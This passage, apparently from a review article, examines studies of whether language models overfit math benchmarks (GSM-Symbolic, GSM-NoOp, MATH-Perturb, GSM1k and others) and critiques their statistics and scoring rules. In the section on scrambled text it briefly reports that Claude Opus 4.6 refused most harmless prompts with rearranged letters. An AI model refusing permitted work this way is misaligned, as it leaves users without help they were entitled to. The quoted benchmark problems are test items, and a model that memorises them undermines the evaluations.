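| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 82.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 → 74.6 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 → 74.6 | 77.0 → 69.9 |

The large drop for Gemma 7B disappears, and the gain for Llama 3 8B becomes a drop. Gemma 2 9B Instruct still does worse on the variants, but by 3.4 points instead of 7.9. Copying errors can't explain all the differences between the two studies. Długosz and colleagues suspect that some models have changed since 2024, or that small details of the prompt differed.

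For the statistics, they used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows some problems to be harder than others. It estimates the chance *p* of a correct answer as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *bV*.

Here *a* sets the overall level, *u* measures how easy each template is, and *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. If *b* is negative, the variants are harder than originals from the same template. To estimate the uncertainty in *b*, the researchers refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Each drawn template kept all its variants, so the analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as independent.

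Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. The fall was statistically significant for eight models. If the variants made no real difference to any model's score, about one of the 20 tests would be significant by chance, so some of the eight falls are probably real. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's fall of 20.3 points remained significant.

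The other models may still have been affected. The smallest significant fall was 6.9 points and the largest non-significant one was 7.1, so a fall had to be around 7 points for this test to detect it. With only 100 seed problems, the test would usually miss a real fall of 3 or 4 points. Adding seed problems would make smaller falls easier to detect, while adding variants of the same problems would hardly help.

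The new results support Mirzadeh and colleagues on consistency. Gemma 2 27B Instruct, the most consistent model, was always right or always wrong on only 56 of the 100 templates, and Gemma 7B on only 10. Changing the names and numbers often changed whether these models got the answer right, even if it barely changed their average scores.

### Arithmetic, tracking and wording

Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes of the significant falls in the eight models. They first confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

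To measure the effect, the researchers added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts their digits. For Sophie's original problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, the sum is 5.1. For a variant with 50, 40, 60 and 250, it is 7.5. When they included this measure in the regression, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

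Larger numbers don't fully explain the falls in those four models. By the published estimates, they account for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini, on the regression scale, but only about a fifth in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct. The falls in the two Gemma models were only just significant, so a small change was enough to make them no longer significant.

The researchers also tried four other prompts. One reworded the solutions to the worked examples, and another set those solutions out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer would do the arithmetic. These are the scores on the originals and variants for four models, with the simpler of the two Python prompts:

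| Model | Original prompt | Reworded examples | Examples with headings | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 |

Phi-2, the model with the largest fall, gives the clearest result. It does much worse on the variants when it has to do the arithmetic itself, but not when it writes a program to do it. Apparently it can still turn the changed problem into the right calculation, but then gets the calculation wrong. Its fall is therefore poor evidence that models only copy familiar solutions.

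For Gemma 2B, the gap between scores on the originals and the variants disappears when the headings help to organise the facts, so the researchers suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. This explanation is weaker, because the gap closes mainly through a drop in the score on the originals, from 19 to 12, while the score on the variants rises by only 2.5 points.

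Llama 3 8B has trouble with the format. When given either changed set of written examples, it often gave an empty answer, even to the original problems. Długosz and colleagues compare this to a person doing badly when trying to do two things at once.

The researchers think Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral rely on patterns from their training data, because the models' scores fall only with the original prompt and larger numbers don't explain the falls. That is the closest the study comes to evidence of overfitting. But with the headings, Gemma's score on the variants rose by 10 points, almost to its score on the originals. It could solve many variants it had failed before, so its score on the originals may not have been inflated by much. The researchers describe these causes as hypotheses that need to be checked by looking inside the models.

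### Harder problems and stricter scoring

Other researchers have made templates from competition problems. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues made a "functional" version of the MATH benchmark, in which problems get new numbers and new answers. RV-Bench, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is another templated set of harder problems.

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) used three sets of American competition problems from 2023 to 2025 (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25). They were particularly interested in models trained by reinforcement learning. Earlier work had found that such training can raise benchmark scores even when the rewards are random or wrong, which suggests that some of the gains may have little to do with learning mathematics.

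In one AMC23 problem, Alicia and Beth live 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. They meet 27 miles from Alicia's home. In the template, Alicia's speed is *x* and Beth's is 30 − *x*, so the answer is 45*x*/30, or 1.5*x*, the same rule as for the robe. Another template asks for the angle between two lines but adjusts both slopes so that the answer is always 45 degrees, which a model could get right from memory every time.

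Yao and colleagues made up to five variants of each problem and scored models in two ways. The loose score is the average share of variants the model gets right. The strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model gets all its variants right. They recommend the strict score as the main measure because a model that understands a problem should solve it with any suitable numbers.

These are some of the results for AIME24, in per cent:

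| Model | Original problems | Variants, loose score | Variants, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 |
| Light-R1-7B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 |

Light-R1-7B's strict score is 17 points below its score on the original problems, but its loose score is only 0.2 points below, so almost the entire drop comes from the scoring rule. Changing the numbers alone lowers Oat-Zero-7B's score by 11.7 points, which is a much better reason to suspect overfitting.

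A strict score is lower even for a model that has memorised nothing. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of five variants, independently, it will solve all five only 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). Real models do better because they tend to succeed or fail on all the variants of a problem together. But Yao and colleagues allowed some randomness in the models' answers, so a model could fail the strict test even if all five questions were identical. A fairer comparison would be to ask the original question five times and require five correct answers.

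The choice of score strongly affects the paper's main finding. For the six models with about 7 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues report strict scores that are on average 47.9% lower than the original scores on AMC23, 58.8% lower on AIME24 and 72.9% lower on AIME25. Averaging the published loose results in the same way gives drops of about 15%, 16% and 14%. The loose results still suggest that these models do worse with new numbers, but they don't show the drop growing from one competition to the next. The strict score exaggerates the drop on harder problems because a model that often fails individual variants will rarely get a whole group right.

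Yao and colleagues use the loose score to separate contamination from inconsistency, but it can't separate contamination from a difference in difficulty. On AIME25, the four strongest models, from four different developers, all lost between 6.3 and 6.9 points by the loose score. All four may have seen the originals in training, but such similar losses could also come from a few templates whose new numbers make the problem harder. AIME25 has only 30 original problems, so two such templates would be enough to produce a loss of this size.

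## Tests that reword, distract or alter the problem

A template changes the numbers in a problem but not the solution method. Other tests reword the problem, add a fact, add steps, or change a condition so that the usual method fails. The more a change alters the mathematics, the harder it is to interpret a lower score, because the new problem may be more difficult.

Researchers had built two such sets from GSM8K before Apple's work appeared. Shi and colleagues made GSM-IC in 2023 by adding irrelevant sentences to the problems. In 2024, Li and colleagues made GSM-Plus, which has eight variations of each problem, including changed numbers, inserted sentences and rewritten text. Several later tests focus on one kind of change, which makes it easier to find the cause of a failure.

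### Rewording

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) puts 130 competition problems into different stories, as a teacher might to stop pupils copying from each other. Half the problems came from the MATH benchmark and half from other past competitions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote every problem twice, changing the story and the letter for the unknown but keeping the numbers and the answer. The researchers checked all 520 rewritten problems by hand.

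Scores fell for 28 of the 34 models, and the average change across all 34 was a fall of 2.5 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original problems | Reworded problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 79.4 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | −3.3 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |

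Most of these changes are small for a test of this size. GPT-5's fall equals one problem out of 130, and Claude Opus's score on the original problems has a standard error of about 3.8 points. As with GSM-Symbolic, all the models answered the same original problems, so the 28 falls are not 28 independent findings. The fall for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a very small model, is harder to attribute to chance.

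If the models depended on the exact wording of a famous benchmark, rewording should lower their scores more on the MATH problems than on the others. According to the published results, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points on the MATH half and 3.5 points on the other half. This is evidence against dependence on the wording, but not against memorised answers. The problems from other competitions were also harder for most models. Claude Opus solved 94% of the MATH originals and 57% of the others, and a small change may matter more when a model already gets many problems wrong.

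Even rewording a problem can accidentally change its mathematics. In one original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both are paid per dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same whether Denali took on 4*x* additional dogs or Nate gave *x* of his dogs to Denali. So (16 + 4*x*)/12 = (16 + *x*)/(12 − *x*), which gives *x* = 5.

In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 rare first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same whether she acquired 4*y* more first editions or he gave her *y* signed copies. The answer key still has 5. But a signed copy need not be a first edition, so on a literal reading Bob's gift leaves Alice with 16 first editions. The equation is then (16 + 4*y*)/12 = 16/(12 − *y*), which gives *y* = 8.

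This item may have influenced the design of the whole test. Kirtane and colleagues first tried four styles of rewording on a single problem, apparently this one, and asked each model every version five times. OpenAI's o1-mini always solved the original and the two versions in which dogs or books change hands. It always failed the collectors' version and one about farmers who grow different crops, which has the same flaw. GPT-4o did almost the same. The researchers then chose the collectors' style for the full test, partly because strong models did worst on it, although those models may only have been reading the question literally.

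### Adding a fact that doesn't matter

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The problem comes from GSM-NoOp, a set that Mirzadeh and colleagues made by adding clauses like this to GSM-Symbolic. (A "no-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.) The clause sounds relevant but leaves the answer unchanged. The falls were far larger than those from new names and numbers:

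| Model | GSM-Symbolic | With a useless clause | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

These falls are too large to be explained by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues think models turn statements into calculations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever they see the word "discount". They suggest that the training data contained only problems in which every fact was needed.

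If so, the models learned a habit that works on almost all school problems. That would be a weakness, but not benchmark overfitting, because a model with this habit would do just as well on new ordinary problems as on GSM8K.

The result also depends on whether the added clauses are irrelevant to the answer. The clause in the kiwi problem is fairly clearly irrelevant, since small kiwis still count as kiwis, but two other examples from the paper are less clear.

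In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, all at current prices. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview wrongly took off 10%. However, "assuming that" normally introduces something the solver needs, so the clause is misleading as well as irrelevant.

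The other problem has 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. It asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer is going to give 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins to charity. Giving food away doesn't change what it cost, so the expected answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models instead compared the 7 loaves and 8 muffins left over, and got 63 − 24 = $39. One model's output described this as the cost of what the buyer would keep, which is a plausible reason for the question to mention the donation.

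### Checking whether the clause is irrelevant

An independent retest in March 2026 examined how much such second readings matter. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each of the usable clauses was irrelevant, and accepted only 117.

On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had losses similar to those Apple had reported. On the 117 accepted questions, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no loss. One accepted clause mentions a discount on orders of 50 or more, which doesn't apply because the customer buys fewer. One rejected clause mentions that the goods were on sale for €12 last month, which gives the solver two prices to choose from.

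This is good evidence that ambiguous questions can cause a large fall in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of Apple's result came from them. The judge was a language model, and it may have rejected the clauses that tend to mislead language models. The remaining questions would then be easy for them whether or not the rejected ones were ambiguous. Opus, the second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, so they disagreed a good deal about which clauses were irrelevant. The models lost almost no accuracy with either judge.

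One of Apple's experiments suggests that ambiguity wasn't the only problem, at least for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a useless clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have shown the models which reading the tester wanted, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Adding an unrelated sentence to the problem also avoids a second interpretation. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted sentences from other GSM8K problems. For example, a story about a man who buys and repairs a house might also mention that he runs 60 metres in each sprint. The last column below is for problems with twice as many added sentences as original ones.

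| Model | Original | One added sentence | Twice as many added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 | 71.3 | 32.1 |

GPT-4o's score fell 2 points with an unrelated sentence added and 32 points with Apple's clauses. It could clearly ignore a stray number that had no connection with the question. Small models had much more trouble, mostly when the added sentence contained a number. When it had no number ("He keeps running to exercise"), most models scored about the same as before.

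Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from each problem. The models still gave the expected answer to 20% to 40% of the problems, which the researchers take as a sign of memory or pattern matching. This is weak evidence of either, because a model can sometimes infer the missing question from the rest of the problem. For example, if a man buys a house, pays for repairs and raises its value, the obvious question is how much profit he made.

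None of these studies gave the same questions to people. Pupils might well subtract the small kiwis or leave out the donated bread, especially if they are used to problems where every number matters.

### Irrelevant passages in an economics exam

Distractions also affect newer models on much harder problems. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage typically added 37 words to a problem of about 226. Akimitsu also asked for an explanation in half the prompts and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 45,000 scored answers.

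The models answered 58.7% of the ordinary problems correctly, and adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. Every model did worse with it except Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 0.2 points. The worst affected model lost 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy, but the passage still lowered it by about the same amount.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because three groups of models lost similar numbers of points:

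| Type of model | Without the passage | With the passage | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their correct answers, while those with no reasoning mode lost nearly a third. This doesn't prove that reasoning helps, because the last group has only five models and the groups differ in other ways. But a similar loss in points isn't enough to conclude that reasoning offers "no protection".

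The failures were hard to spot. When asked for an explanation, the models gave one about as often with the passage as without it. The errors were in the working, and the answers still followed from it about 85% of the time. In a separate exercise, the models rated the problems as slightly easier with the passage than without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

Akimitsu had never published the problems in this form, so a model could not have memorised them as it might memorise GSM8K. Adding the irrelevant passage still lowered scores a lot. A drop in score after adding a distraction is therefore poor evidence that a model has seen the original problem.

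The secrecy also makes the experiment harder to check. Akimitsu shares the problems only with researchers who request them, so an ordinary reader can't tell whether the added passages are as irrelevant as intended. The answer to a graduate problem may depend on whether a budget limit applies, and an added sentence about costs or tastes could easily seem relevant to that.

### Adding steps

A test can also add clauses that the solver needs. In one GSM-Symbolic problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version called P1, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. P2 adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18.

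The table gives results from Mirzadeh and colleagues for four models of 2024, and from Kirtane and colleagues for two later open models:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | One more clause (P1) | Two more clauses (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 |
| Phi-4 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 88.3 |
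| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 91.5 | 90.1 | 85.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises, which they would expect if the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. But one clause can add several steps. The phone problem, for example, takes about four calculations in its original form, seven in P1 and nine in P2.

If Phi-3-mini makes mistakes at random and gets 80.7% of four-step problems right, it must get each step right about 94.8% of the time. As a rough estimate, it would then solve 69% of seven-step problems and 62% of nine-step ones, but it scored 63.4% and 37.5%. Accumulating mistakes could explain most of the first fall but not the second, so P2 seems to be harder for some other reason too. For example, checking whether a discount applies is a different kind of step from multiplying a price by a number of minutes. The step counts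 come from one problem, so they are only a guide.

Whatever caused the fall in scores, it wasn't a fixed limit of language models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning is about the same size as Phi-3-mini but scored 85.3 on P2, and o1-preview's score did not fall. P1 and P2 cannot detect overfitting by themselves, because their problems are harder and a model that had never seen GSM8K would be expected to do worse on them too.

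### Making the usual method fail

A small edit can make the original solution to a problem wrong even though the problem still looks familiar. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The students wrote two versions of each problem, a simple edit that kept the solution method and a hard edit that changed it. Both versions had a different answer from the original and changed as little of the text as possible.

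In one problem, ten people sit round a table and the organisers pick three at random to give a presentation. The question is how likely the three are to be sitting next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 orders qualify and the probability is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12, which is the answer to the original problem.

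| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. This drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the students were supposed to make problems that need more advanced skills. Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong answers. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods, but these estimates come from only 20 inspected errors.

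Their examples also show that such errors vary from one attempt to the next. When they gave Claude the table problem 20 times, it was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of the kind described above. Another problem asks for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. o1-mini gave the correct answer, 10, in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five it listed every solution, as if answering the original question. The original wasn't in the prompt, so this looks like memorization.

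An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a familiar solution can mislead. They showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the edited version. This helped nearly all the models with the simple edits. With the hard edits, large models solved many problems they had previously failed but failed many they had previously solved, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some answers would have changed anyway, as the repeated trials with Claude show, but a model that always noticed the difference should only have benefited from the example.

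The simple edits give the clearest evidence of memorised problems. Huang and colleagues took 164 of the original problems from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath 13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems, but only 12 after a simple edit. On the test problems, it solved 6 originals and 9 edited versions. The model had apparently memorised individual training problems and could seldom apply the same methods to other problems.

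The stronger models show nothing like this. On the training problems, o1-mini scored 93.9% before the simple edits and 93.3% after. Comparing the two sets is useful because it doesn't assume that the edited problems are exactly as hard as the originals. An edit that makes problems harder should do so in both sets, so a much larger fall on the training problems suggests familiarity with them.

### Scrambling the text

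A tester can also leave every word of the mathematics intact and make the problem difficult to read. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 transformations to the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025. They belong to four groups:

- changes to words, such as inserting "not not" or replacing terms with their opposites and supplying a dictionary;
- two problems mixed together by line, word or letter, with an instruction to solve only one;
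- sentences, words or letters in reverse order;
- text laid out in a grid, for example in rows that run alternately left to right and right to left.

A program can undo each transformation exactly, and the prompt explains the rule when the model needs it. The model has to recover the original problem and then solve it.

Averaged over the transformations, accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, about as much as that of the weakest open models, but this was because it refused to work on most of the prompts that involved rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat these prompts as attempts to smuggle in forbidden instructions.

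A refusal is a failure for anyone who wanted the answer, but it isn't evidence about a model's mathematical ability. Trouble reading the text is also separate from mathematical ability. When the rows of the grid alternated in direction, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3 scored 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns instead, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the drop must come from difficulty recovering the text.

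Part of the cause is probably that models read text as tokens, which scattering the letters breaks up. Two of the open models scored zero on some of the transformations that scattered letters.

A third source of lost marks is the limit on reply length. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. When the text ran round the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B got nothing right and wrote 27,000 tokens on average, so many of its replies must have come close to the limit or hit it. Qwen3 used only about 13,000 tokens on the grid with text in columns, so the limit is unlikely to explain most of its failures there.

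Other studies show how much this choice can matter. In Akimitsu's pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit a limit of 8,000 tokens on three of six calls. Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000, avoided hosting companies that cut replies short, and left unfinished answers out of the results. Kirtane and colleagues let open models write up to 14,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning at length, scored 75.3 on their original problems, while the older Qwen3-4B scored 82.3. Unfinished answers could explain the lower score, but the researchers don't report how many there were.

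The final score on a scrambled problem combines all these stages. If a model attempts a share *a* of the problems, finishes a share *f* of those, reads a share *r* of the finished ones correctly and solves a share *s* of those it has read correctly, then

score = *a* × *f* × *r* × *s*,

as long as it gets no marks by luck. A model that refuses half the prompts and is right on 96% of the rest scores 48%. So does one that attempts everything, reads everything correctly and can solve only 48% of the problems. A tester can tell them apart by counting refusals and unfinished replies, and by asking the model to write out the recovered problem before solving it.

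Golikov and colleagues describe the weaker models as overfitted to standard formatting. This differs from benchmark overfitting, since a model that struggles with text in columns might still solve a new competition problem with a standard layout. The test could also miss benchmark overfitting, because the answers stay the same and a model could have memorized them.

To remove the reading trouble, the researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, graded only the last, and raised the limit to 128,000 tokens. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The researchers attribute this to the earlier working distracting the model. In the three models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention (the weight a model gives to each part of the text) in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier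 problems. They didn't reduce that attention to see whether accuracy recovered, so it may accompany the mistakes without causing them.

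## Newly written problems and traces of leaked test items

A variant shares something with its seed problem, usually the solution method, and a seemingly harmless change can make the problem harder. Researchers can avoid both difficulties by having people write entirely new problems, or by looking for direct signs that a model has seen the old ones.

### A second GSM8K

The best-known set of new problems is GSM1k, from the data company Scale AI. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write problems in the style of GSM8K without using language models, then compared 63 models' results on the two sets. The work cost about $180,000.

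Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he has to sell them at $44 each. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed 170 more, leaving 1,205, to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Matching the size of the answers avoids one of the main objections later raised to GSM-Symbolic.

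Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the new problems matched the old ones:

- 19 people looked at groups of five problems, four old and one new, and picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%;
- 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k;
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

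The first result is within the range of chance. The second rules out a large difference in difficulty, but 14 people are too few to rule out a difference of a few per cent. GPT-2 is little help in comparing the difficulty of the two sets, since it solves less than 1% of either.

Pythia-12B is a slightly better check. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a new way to detect contamination, recommends a Pythia model as a control because its training data predate the wide circulation of GSM8K. In the GSM1k results, Pythia-12B solved 3.6% of the old problems and 2.5% of the new ones, or 4.9% and 3.0% with a different prompt. One such gap among 63 models could be luck, but it could also mean that GSM1k is a little harder for weak models.

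Zhang and colleagues kept the problems private at first, promising to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The problems are now public on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Newer models may have trained on them, so GSM1k is most useful as evidence about models from 2024 and earlier.

### Which models did worse

These are the results for nine models, in per cent. The last column is for a prompt whose worked examples don't come from GSM8K. (Rounding explains differences of 0.1.)

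| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
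| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | +3.1 | −6.4 |

The largest fall was 8 points. A summary on the Scale Labs website gives 13%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets.

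With more than 1,200 problems in each set, a fall of about 3 points is statistically significant for a model that scores around 80%. In the retest of GSM-Symbolic, which used 100 seed problems, the fall had to be about 7 points. GSM1k can't be harder for every model, because Claude 3 Opus and a few others did better on it.

The results for single models, however, depend a good deal on the prompt. By the published z-scores, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k with the standard prompt and 12 with the other, but only five did with both: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Phi-1.5, Xwin-Math-13B and Command. Zhang and colleagues are right that the same families tend to do worse with either prompt, and that claim is better supported than one about any particular model.

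DeepSeek-Math solved 79.5% of MathCheck's problems but only 18.7% of GSM8K with the standard prompt here, probably because the marking program couldn't read its answer format. With the other prompt, its GSM8K score rose to 76.0% and it had the second-largest fall of all the models, a sign of overfitting that a tester using only the standard prompt would have missed.

### Why strong models lost so little

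Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small falls among the strongest models. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large is the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. It would be odd for the company to clean the data for only its largest model.

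Memorised answers raise a model's score only on problems it can't otherwise solve. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of GSM1k, so even perfect memory of GSM8K could have added only about 7 points to its GSM8K score. Because of sampling error, a comparison with GSM1k might not have detected memorisation of nearly a third of the problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Even then, its GSM8K score would have been a roughly accurate measure of its skill.

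The same calculation changes the order of the weaker models. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest fall, but memorising about 12% of the problems it couldn't solve would account for it. Math-Shepherd had far fewer unsolved problems, and would have had to memorise 29% of them to account for its smaller fall.

Even the most overfitted models could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 solved half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an overfitted model is worse than its benchmark score suggests, but not necessarily unable to reason. In their data, benchmark scores overstate performance by at most 8 points.

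### Whether leaked questions caused the falls

A model usually gives a text a higher probability if it saw that text in training. To look for signs of this, Zhang and colleagues calculated an average for each GSM8K test question,

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *c* is the number of characters and each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token. Models that found the GSM8K questions more probable tended to do worse on GSM1k.

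The strength of this link is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. The abstract gives the square of the rank correlation as 0.36, but the analysis gives the correlation itself as 0.36, which would make the square 0.13. The link therefore explains either 36% or 13% of the variation in the models' ranks, which leaves most of it unexplained in both cases.

Several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k but assigned the GSM8K questions comparatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of its working, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those scores passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned the GSM8K questions high probability, and their developers found a few of the questions in the training data. These models did about as well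 on GSM1k, so a small leak may add very little to the score.

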